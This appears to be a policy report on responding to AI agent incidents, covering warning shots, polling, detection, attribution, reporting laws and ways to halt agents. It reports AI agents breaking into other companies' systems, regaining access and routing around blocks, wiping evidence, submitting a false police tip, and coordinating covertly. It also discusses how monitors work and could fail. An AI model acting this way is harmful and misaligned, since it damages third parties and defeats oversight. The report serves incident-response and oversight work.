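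COVID-19 was a far larger shock, and by most estimates it killed more than 15 million people. The companion uses one narrow test of what governments learned: whether they restricted laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. Biosecurity experts had worried about leaks from such work before 2020. Scientists still disagree about whether a leak started the pandemic, but even a modest chance that one did might seem reason enough to tighten the rules. According to If Anyone Builds It, the research was still largely unrestricted as of August 2025, and the subject had become so politicised that new restrictions may have been harder to introduce than before. Governments have also done surprisingly little about cheaper precautions, such as stockpiling protective equipment or cleaning the air in buildings.

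Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 began to spread, but left the rules for sharing pathogens and vaccines to later talks. Governments moved far faster after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, when they agreed on two conventions within months.

The drug disasters had an undisputed cause, a product that officials could take off the shelves, and a bill already in Congress. COVID-19 had a disputed origin, and precautions against the next pandemic would be expensive and affect almost everyone. An AI incident could resemble either case. But examples like these don't show how often disasters lead to reform, because people are more likely to remember the disasters that did.

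### The dispute over AI warning shots

Some people who fear the most capable future AI systems hope that a smaller disaster will persuade governments to act in time. Others think this hope is an excuse for delay.

Researchers in AI governance have tried to set out the conditions under which a harmful AI incident would lead to restrictions on AI development. The incident must come early enough for action to matter, be sudden and shocking enough for people to notice, and be surprising enough to change their minds. People must believe that AI caused it and respond by wanting to restrain AI development rather than buying more AI for protection. Somebody must also have a workable policy ready.

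A pandemic engineered with AI's help would shock people, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and governments would probably want more AI to develop vaccines. Some cyberattacks get more public attention than others. In 2015 attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline damaged no physical equipment, but drivers in the southeastern United States queued for fuel and the White House became involved.

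By these standards, the July 2026 break-in was sudden and had a clear cause, because OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. But it caused little shock, because almost nobody outside the two companies had to do anything differently the next day. A cyberattack that same month disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, which households depend on, but there was no confirmation that AI had played any part.

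The conditions come mostly from imagined events, so nobody knows how well they predict real ones. People can also help bring some of the conditions about, since investigators can establish a cause and specialists can write policies in advance. The list also sets an unusually high standard because it is meant for people who want to stop the development of superintelligence. A government that responded to an attack by strengthening its hospitals and power grid would not meet that standard, but this would be a good result for anyone trying to limit the damage from AI agents.

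*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, raises a more basic objection, that a warning shot is something people infer rather than observe. By definition nothing terrible happened, so an event that one person takes as a warning will look to another like a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney could not carry out its threats, and after Microsoft patched the chatbot, people began to find Sydney funny.

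Gwern points out that people treat the near misses of the Cold War as proof that nuclear war was never likely. Accident investigators call a similar pattern in workplaces "normalization of deviance". Staff see a fault, nothing bad follows, and they stop regarding it as a fault. The OpenAI staff who let a test continue on June 27 may have been doing something similar.

An organisation can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance which events require a response. Aviation authorities collect and study reports of near misses without first needing agreement on how frightening each one was. A developer can likewise decide to stop a test whenever agents communicate without authorisation. But no one can impose such a rule on the public or on a parliament, so Gwern's argument is harder to answer in their case.

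A related view is that harmful events raise public concern about AI only when people already understand the risk. Suppose an AI system causes deaths at many hospitals. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a faulty update, and most people would have lost interest by the time investigators found the real cause. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar argument. People used to predict that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people showed little concern.

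The flood studies suggest that this claim is too strong. People in dry towns bought insurance after watching the news, apparently without understanding their own risk any better. Few voters in 1962 could have explained how the government approved drugs. People seem to need very little prior knowledge to feel strongly. Understanding matters more afterward, when someone has to turn the alarm into a sensible rule, and that may require only a few hundred well-prepared officials and specialists rather than an educated public.

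If Anyone Builds It argues that any disaster people survive will probably involve a fairly weak AI, since a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that gave them time to respond. People may then learn the wrong lesson. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the real danger was bad people, or that a smarter model would have refused to help. Its companion adds that AI developers, unlike NASA's engineers, cannot find out exactly what went wrong inside their systems, and instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

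That is a serious argument about superintelligence, but it is weaker for the incidents that concern emergency planners. The July agents were not superintelligent, but their attack still exposed failures at OpenAI that would matter in a worse case. The company could start correcting those failures without fully understanding its model. However, success against weak agents could make people overconfident. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning, for example, might work for years and then fail against a more capable system.

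### American opinion before and after July 2026

American opinion of AI seems to have changed little after the break-in, which suggests that concern does not simply follow damage. The best available comparison comes from a question that one pollster asked three times. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). By March 2026, the figure was 55% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). At the end of September, after the break-in and a month of public warnings, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported 53% and described opinion as little changed.

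The large increase therefore came before July, in a year without any comparable AI disaster. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that growing majorities feared that AI would take jobs and damage education. People can easily picture these harms happening to them, so the pattern fits availability fairly well even though no single event caused it. The question about daily life is also a poor measure of concern about AI agents, because somebody could become much more worried about agents escaping control without changing their answer.

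Concern about AI can also fall. Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. That share dropped to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026. The drop is roughly what Downs would have predicted, but the quick rebound is not.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%, and leaders of major AI companies called for slower development. Attention rose sharply, and CBS News, The Economist, Reuters and Quinnipiac published polls on AI within two weeks. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 69% of Americans had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried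 about the impact of AI* linked its findings to a week of warnings.

None of this followed new damage. Warnings from people inside the industry about their own employers' work seem to have attracted more notice than the break-in itself. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about "rogue AI agents". But the two can't be separated completely, because the warnings came less than two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, and the attack may have made them more believable.

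Public opinion moved much less than attention did. Reuters found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. The poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points, so the increase could be chance. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a faster change. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a majority with a negative view. That does not show a jump from 39%, because pollsters word their questions differently and about half of the people in the Reuters poll were unsure or did not answer.

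Support for precautions was already broad. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought in October that development was too fast, and about eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

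The public is therefore already largely concerned, and politicians have little reason to wait for more concern before acting. The polls do not show whether people would vote on the issue or accept the cost of preparing for an emergency, and Healy and Malhotra's results give reason for caution about assuming either.

Concern about the most extreme risk, that AI could end humanity, also appears to be becoming partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. The figure for liberals has since risen to 61%, while the figure for conservatives is 44%. Ortutay and Sanders found concern about the speed of AI development in both parties, but also report that President Trump resisted slowing down because he feared China would gain an advantage. In Kingdon's terms, the public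 had recognised a problem by the autumn of 2026, but political support had not yet formed around a particular solution.

### Hasty and misdirected laws

A policy window can make a bad law as easy to pass as a good one. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of the September 11 attacks, which gave some US officials an excuse to do what they already wanted and overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq. The companion mentions this odd precedent partly as encouragement, because a small AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence.

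The September 11 attacks also drew money away from other dangers. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on natural disaster preparedness, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. They attribute the drop to a shift in priorities towards terrorism. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. A government that focused entirely on AI agents after an incident could be similarly unprepared for ordinary cyberattacks or equipment failures.

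Even a successful law has drawbacks that are easy to miss during a crisis. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law, passed after thalidomide, had sharply reduced the number of new medicines and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers dispute his figures, but few people in 1962 would have listened to anyone who asked whether the law might harm patients.

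Lawmakers may be drawn to the most visible parts of AI. Data centres are large, noisy and close to voters' homes, and Ortutay and Sanders report that they became prominent in major political races before the November 2026 elections. Blocking a new data centre might slow AI development a little, but it would not give anyone the authority to shut down agents running in existing ones. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to cause harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. A law that reflected those priorities might punish criminals severely but do nothing about a company that loses track of its own tests.

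The July break-in by AI agents could have prompted a harmful rule, such as a ban on open-weight models that can analyse computer attacks or a requirement for strict safety filters on every model. Either rule would have obstructed Hugging Face's own investigation.

Gallagher suggests selling flood insurance for several years at a time, or renewing it automatically, so that homeowners stay covered after their worry fades. A legislature can likewise maintain preparedness by giving an emergency office permanent staff and requiring it to hold regular exercises. Gallagher also warns that some homeowners may buy too much insurance after a flood that is weak evidence of their own risk. A law passed within weeks of an AI incident could also overreact to a single event, so it should require the legislature to review it by a set date, late enough for investigators to have established what happened.

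## Detecting, attributing and reporting an incident

During the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and nobody could trace the attack until the two companies compared what they had. To respond faster, people have to notice an incident sooner, trace it to a model and an operator, and tell somebody who can act.

### Where the signs appear

The developer usually has the best view of what an agent is trying to do. If the model runs on the developer's servers, monitoring software there can read every instruction, command and piece of written reasoning. The developer sees much less of how the agent affects other people. A log may show that an agent submitted a form, but not that the form belonged to a police department or that somebody relied on it.

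A cloud provider can see accounts, payments, network traffic and how heavily its chips are used. It does not normally inspect what its customers run, so a stolen account running many agents can look like it belongs to a busy customer.

The victim's security team sees strange logins, altered files and missing data, but not the instructions behind them. It may also deal with the problem without asking where it came from. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, which they could do without anyone knowing that an AI had written it. A security company's scanner had also run the package, which sent some of the company's credentials to the model.

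Outsiders are sometimes the first to notice an incident. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a little-known German website. The agents had used the site to share answers during a web research task. They identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed the incident after the group published its findings in September 2026.

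### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that involved inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. The model filled in a form there and indicated that it might know something about one of the murders.

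Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until then. They searched the website's records and found the tip labeled as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them.

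Anthropic and the website both had records of the event all along: the transcript (the log of what the model wrote and did) and the tip. But the tip looked like ordinary spam to the people who received it, and Anthropic was not yet looking for this kind of behaviour. Labelling the tip as spam kept it from harming the investigation, but also removed the most likely reason for a detective to call Anthropic.

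Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case and several others on October 9. In some, Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data behind a fee or an access token. Others involved sensitive forms and link-shortening services. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

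Most of these cases came from a review that began in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that Anthropic first searched its cybersecurity tests, then other runs where Claude could have reached the internet, and looked for minor cases only after finding no more severe ones. That order makes sense when reviewers are scarce, but it leaves small incidents until last. The operator of one link-shortening service had contacted Anthropic themselves. The company has cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably.

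Anthropic did not publish how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it had reviewed or what share of runs went wrong. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the false tip was an isolated event or one of hundreds.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a company runs a million agent tasks a day and that ten of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. (All these numbers are invented.) Every day the monitor raises 9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

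9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

or about one in 1,100. This happens because dangerous runs are so rare. The same monitor would do very well where they are common. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the internet deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. With a rate like that, about 96% of the imaginary monitor's alarms would be real.

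At the imaginary company, a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, so checking them all would require about 70 people on duty at all hours. With only 50, the queue would grow by roughly 2,800 alarms a day, and after a week a new alarm would wait more than two and a half days to be read. The monitor would have caught the dangerous run within seconds, but no one would have read the alarm in time to act on it.

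The obvious remedy is a second automatic check. If it passes on 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, people receive about 108 alarms a day, of which eight or nine are real. One person on duty could just about keep up. However, the company now misses about one and a half dangerous runs a day instead of one. These figures also hold only if the two checks' errors are unrelated. If both use similar models, an agent that fools the first is more likely to fool the second.

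OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is practical only if few alarms reach them. The people on duty also need to know what the agent's task was, because an action that is normal in one test may be a break-in in another. They need the authority to stop the agent themselves, because finding a manager at three in the morning can use up much of the 30 minutes.

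A company can also stop an agent first and check afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A slow human response then does much less harm, because the agent is no longer running. For the imaginary company, though, the same policy would interrupt 10,000 harmless tasks a day. That may be tolerable in internal tests, but it would be much harder to accept if the tasks were payroll runs or hospital bookings, so people need to be more certain before ordering a stop that would do more damage.

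In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports searching about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into other people's systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude itself reviewed those. The search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. Internet access is often legitimate, so the rest were not exactly false alarms, but a human team would have needed more than 750 working years to read them at ten minutes each.

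The company already knew about all four. It had found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering material for METR, and they included the fourth case, a break-in from January. The larger search found all four again, which is reassuring, but it may still have missed unknown cases, particularly if they look different from the known ones.

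### Tracing an act to a model, an operator and a cause

Investigators first need to establish whether an AI agent was involved. Clues include speed, work that continues without a break, and attempts that change sensibly after each failure. None is conclusive, because a human attacker can write a program that runs all night or ask a chatbot for help. Traces an agent leaves behind, such as notes to other agents or fragments of its instructions, are better evidence. Hugging Face had enough such material to conclude that an autonomous system had attacked it.

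Identifying the model is harder. An agent may state which company made it, but models sometimes get this wrong, and a person can make an agent give any name. Writing style is also weak evidence. The most reliable method is to give the suspected developer exact times and excerpts of text to match against its logs, which works only if the developer has kept the logs and is willing to check them. In the German case, the agents had already named OpenAI, but the company's confirmation still mattered because such claims are unreliable.

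To find out who was running the agent, investigators trace accounts, payments and network addresses, usually with help from cloud companies and sometimes with a court order. These may lead to another victim instead of the operator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly from an application they had taken over, so its owner could easily have looked like the culprit. When the suspect is a foreign state, investigators may have to rely on intelligence that they cannot publish, and officials in a RAND exercise disagreed over attribution.

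Investigators also need to establish whether somebody ordered the act, it was an accident, or the system acted on its own initiative. The choice Gruetzemacher describes between automatic halts and a planned escalation depends on the answer. To find it, investigators need the instructions the agent received, the settings of its environment and a record of its reasoning. Nearly all of this belongs to the operator, who may have the most to lose from handing it over.

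Anthropic's four break-ins show that an incident can have a mixture of causes. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was instructed to attack a simulated network and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. An interviewee quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to calling such agents rogue, because they were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

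That is only partly right. In one case Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, in which case its next step would be a real attack, but decided it was probably in a simulation. To test how much this belief mattered, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real and ran the model again. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. People had ordered an attack and accidentally connected it to real targets, but the model decided to continue despite strong signs of danger.

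Rerunning an agent in this way requires both the model and the full transcript. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence in its four cases. But Fortune reported that agents running on Mythos in the UK institute's tests created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Investigators therefore need copies of the logs stored where the agent cannot reach them.

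Open-weight models make nearly all of this harder, because there may be no developer with logs to search and no cloud account to trace. If investigators seize a copy of the model, they can compare it with published files. An unaltered copy will match exactly, and a modified one will often still resemble its original. But this identifies only the model, which thousands of people may have downloaded. Investigators must then find the operator mainly through seized hardware, payment records and ordinary police work.

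### What RAND found in 2025 and what has changed

The RAND study by Somani and colleagues, published in July 2025, found that governments and companies shared no framework for analysing a loss of control. Experts did not agree on which abilities could lead to one, how safeguards would affect those abilities, or which warning signs were most useful. Companies' safety policies handled escalation differently, and none of this work had produced a clear threshold for an emergency response.

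Detection depended mainly on developers testing their models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with little independent checking. Somani and colleagues warned that models might behave differently in tests than in use. They recommended a shared definition with criteria for detection, better benchmarks, regular exercises, mandatory reporting and protection for employees who raise concerns.

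Reporting has changed the most since then. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed to cover the most capable models. The European Union's rules for such models now apply as well. California also protects some employees who report violations. Outside organizations are doing more checking too. METR studied the July attack at OpenAI's offices, and the UK institute discovered misconduct by Anthropic's model in the institute's own tests.

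Gaps in definitions and thresholds remain. The new laws define when a company must file a report, but not when a government should declare an emergency. Developers still do most of the detecting. RAND's warning about tests has held up, though in a form that RAND did not emphasise. Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a test when it was connected to the real world.

### Who must report what

The table compares developers' main duties as of December 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and its voluntary code of practice sets the specific deadlines.

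| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What** | Critical safety incidents, mainly those causing death, injury or catastrophic damage | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Serious incidents, including deaths, major harm to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure |
| **To whom** | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if lives are in immediate danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
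| **How soon** | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours after establishing that an incident occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| **What the recipient can do** | Pass reports to other officials; the attorney general can seek fines for failing to report | Oversee developers; the attorney general can seek fines | Demand information, evaluate the model, require corrections and impose fines |

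California's AI law, SB 53, sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also covers smaller incidents in which a loss of control or the theft of a model leads to death or injury. It covers models that deceive their developers to escape control too, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

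The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover it (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, although lawyers could argue about whether the EU AI Act covers a research model that nobody outside the company could use.

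Reporting deadlines also matter less when detection is slow. The law as passed counts the 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, although an analysis by the California State Assembly described them as running from the incident itself. A developer that took seven months to find a break-in, as Anthropic did with the January break-in, would still have 15 days to report it. So a company that monitors less has less to report, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for monitoring.

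Even a prompt report may arrive too late to help with containment. The attack on Hugging Face ended less than five days after its first preparations, so a report after 15 days could help only later victims. During an attack, the victim needs a phone number at the developer that someone answers even at night. The 24-hour rule is more useful in an emergency, but it applies only when people are in immediate physical danger.

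California accepts incident reports from members of the public as well as developers. The state's bill, in a copy published by the law firm Sidley, requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for both. The owner of a small website could therefore report thousands of strange posts to the state without first proving whose agents wrote them.

### How much more companies should report

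The Philadelphia tip would not have met any of the three thresholds. A law could require companies to report every unauthorised action, however small, but then a serious report might sit unread among hundreds of reports of mistaken form submissions. The imaginary company with 10,000 alarms a day had the same problem. The agency's staff would also know less about each case than the developer does.

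Companies could instead report each break-in and each case of communication between agents individually, and send regular totals for minor cases. The totals would need to include the number of runs searched, since ten incidents in a thousand runs is a far higher rate than ten in a billion. Officials could read the totals quickly and use any sudden rise to decide where to look. After the German incident, OpenAI argued that developers need standards for when to share cases of misalignment.

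The question of secrecy is harder because some of it protects the victims. Anthropic withheld the names of affected organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security (statute text published by Counsel Stack). The copies legislators receive may omit material that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

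An agency can keep a victim's name secret and still warn others about the method of attack. The reason for withholding from the public how many incidents each company has reported is less clear. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report could contain useful counts or very little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

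Public databases fill part of the gap, but they depend on what companies disclose and journalists report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents through news coverage. Its entry on the break-ins by Anthropic's models, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), lists three organisations affected between April and July. Eight days after the entry's date, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

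Companies have a reason to say little about an incident because a candid report can become evidence in a lawsuit. A lawyer may advise staff not to write down that they ignored an alarm. Aviation has partly addressed this problem. In the United States, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. AI developers could receive similar protection for promptly reporting near misses. That protection should not cover claims by people they have harmed, because developers could then avoid liability by filing a report.

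Employees can also report what their employers leave out. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a company breaks the law if it fails to meet California's reporting duties, and that whistleblower protection covers staff who disclose this. SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. But an employee who had found the Philadelphia tip in July would have had no missing report to disclose, because the law did not require one.

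## Stopping agents at companies and data centres

Once staff believe an alarm may be real, they have to decide how much to stop. Pausing one test inconveniences a research team, while disconnecting a data centre cuts off every business that uses it. If they stop too little, some agents keep running, and it may take days for anyone to notice.

### From pausing a run to isolating a building

Companies have five main measures, listed here in rough order of disruption. They can take several at once.

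| Measure | Who can do it | What it stops | What it breaks | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pausing a run** | The team running the agents | Further actions by those agents | The task, including any half-finished change | New actions in the logs after the pause |
| **Revoking credentials** | The account's owner or the service that issued them | Use of those accounts | Work by people and programs sharing the credentials | Successful logins with cancelled credentials; accounts nobody remembers creating |
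| **Blocking network access** | Network staff or a cloud provider | Contact with outside systems | Updates, backups and ordinary traffic | Connections leaving machines that should be cut off |
| **Suspending an account or model** | A cloud provider or the model's developer | Every agent using that account, or using that model on the developer's servers | Legitimate work by other users | Requests that still get answers; another copy running elsewhere |
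| **Isolating a data centre** | Its operator | Contact between the building and the outside world | Services for every customer in the building | Traffic crossing the boundary; the same activity at another site |

About 1,200 agents were in contact during the July break-in, so stopping one run would have left many others running. Afterwards OpenAI paused its most capable models in all research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked the other workloads one by one. Four weeks later a significant number were still paused. Staff who expect a restart to take that long may hesitate to pause agents.

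Ending a program can also destroy evidence. AI Investigations (2026), an unsigned online playbook for responders, recommends freezing the agent with its memory intact. Before that, it suggests cancelling the agent's access or disconnecting its network, because neither step acts directly on the agent. It generally advises taking the mildest step that stops the harm.

Revoking credentials works best when each agent has its own. If a hundred programs share one password, cancelling it stops all of them. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes a change for business customers of the software-hosting service. In an emergency, administrators previously had to cancel all of a user's credentials together, but they can now cancel one type and leave the trusted ones working.

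Revocation can also be incomplete. Okta's login-management software lets administrators disable an agent so that it cannot obtain new tokens, which are temporary digital passes. Tokens the agent already has keep working until they expire or somebody revokes them. An administrator could therefore see an agent listed as disabled while it was still reading files. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on July 5, but on July 19 agents running on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders therefore need to replace both the credentials and the keys that issue them.

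On July 20 OpenAI initially blocked all outbound connections from the environment where its test agents worked. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach internal services that did. A block has to cover such services too, and staff should check the traffic leaving the network instead of relying on the settings. Blocking the network also does little to protect the machines inside it, because an agent running on the same machine as its model can keep deleting files there.

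A developer can easily suspend a model that nobody outside the company uses. OpenAI stopped its research model and the models derived from it, moved the affected versions to restricted storage and removed available copies from their original locations. Suspending a commercial model would be much more disruptive, because customers' agents would stop partway through their work.

An operator isolates a data centre by closing its outside network links, but can leave the power on to preserve the machines for investigators. Staff need a way in that doesn't depend on those links. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet, and engineers who could no longer log in remotely had to go to the buildings. The outage lasted about six hours.

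Isolating one building is still a Class 0 measure on Gruetzemacher's scale. He expects few incidents to require closing only two or three data centres, because agents that have spread beyond one have probably spread widely.

### Circuit breakers and escalation ladders

Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers suit accidental incidents because breaking the link between the systems usually ends the problem. For example, a company could limit how many decisions an agent makes per minute or require a person's approval at certain points. Such safeguards already exist in other industries, so he thinks AI companies could adopt them now without much political resistance.

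Gruetzemacher prefers the escalation ladder for adversarial incidents because a quick reset would give the system another chance. People deliberately choose and approve each step of the ladder. He borrowed it from Cold War nuclear strategy, where each step was also meant to warn the opponent that worse would follow. For AI, the ladder is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and settle who may authorise what.

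The right step on the ladder depends on how capable the system is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. A system that resists shutdown but has few skills and little access is a nuisance that one company can isolate. A highly capable system that has just escaped is far more dangerous, but acting early is especially valuable because, for a short time, the system may still depend on hardware that responders can identify.

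Gruetzemacher also requires breakers to fail safely. If a breaker is compromised, the systems it protects should be disconnected. A company could do this by giving each agent permission to work for five minutes at a time, renewed by a control server. If the server fails, the permission runs out and the agent stops.

This rule is harder to apply where stopping is dangerous. If agents schedule staff for an intensive care unit, a crashed control server should not leave the ward without a rota. It would be safer to let staff keep reading the existing rota while preventing the agents from changing it.

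### Trading halts and reactor shutdowns

Gruetzemacher cites stock market halts and emergency reactor shutdowns as models for circuit breakers. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m., but a fall of 20% ends trading for the day at any hour. The pause gives traders time to find out what is happening and arrange funding. The index reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

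A badly chosen limit can make things worse. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading when the market fell 5%, and again at 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators suspended the system that week.

A scram is an emergency reactor shutdown. In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When the protection system cuts the current, the rods fall in within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. The triggers vary by design, but in one common American type they include neutron power of about 109% of the rated level and coolant flow below about 90% of normal. Usually at least two independent sensors must register a trigger, so one faulty instrument does not stop the plant. The rods also drop if the magnets lose power, which is the kind of safe failure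 Gruetzemacher wants.

AI agents have no universally accepted measure of danger like the share index for markets or neutron power for reactors. A company can count the servers its agents start or the money they spend, but both rise on a busy day, and a single login that barely changes either may do more harm. Limits on these counts would probably catch a runaway loop but miss a data theft. OpenAI's new monitoring system is closer to a reactor's sensors. Detectors first inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and suspicious cases then go to more thorough automated checks. But the system still only estimates whether behaviour is harmful, whereas a neutron detector measures the reaction itself.

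American stock exchanges also coordinate their halts, so one decision stops trading across the whole market. AI agents, however, may be running at dozens of companies, each with its own circuit breaker or none.

Stopping the machine may not end the danger. A reactor still produces about 6% of its full heat just after shutdown and needs cooling for a long time. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling. Similarly, a hospital that halts its agents safely must still treat its patients without them.

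### When nobody knows what kind of incident it is

Suppose a retailer's stock-control agents start hundreds of cloud servers at two in the morning. They may be caught in a loop, each treating the others' activity as a sign of rising demand, or one of them may be gathering computing power for a purpose nobody gave it. The first hour of logs could look much the same in both cases.

Stopping the new servers at once would be justified whether the cause was an accidental loop or an agent working against the company. The cause mainly affects when it is safe to restart. A loop might need only a corrected setting, but a hostile agent could try again once restarted. A company that doesn't know the cause should therefore halt the agents automatically and require approval to restart them, although this prolongs the outage when the cause turns out to be an accident.

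In July OpenAI resumed its evaluations only two days after opening a security incident, and agents were on the internet again within about a day.

Those agents do not clearly fit Gruetzemacher's adversarial category, because they were mainly pursuing better test results. But they also found new routes after OpenAI blocked old ones, and responders need to prepare for that behaviour whatever the agents' goal. Responders can test for it by applying a narrow block and watching whether the activity stops or resumes elsewhere. If it resumes, they should treat the incident as adversarial. If it stops, that is only weak evidence of an accident, since the agents may have finished or may start again later.

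Escalating one step at a time is also harder to justify against an agent that adapts, because each step takes time and may give the agent information about the response. There is little reason to expect a small step to persuade an AI agent to back down, as it could an opponent in nuclear strategy. Responders would often do better to begin with the mildest measure they expect to be sufficient, even if that means skipping several steps.

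### When a pause is worth its cost

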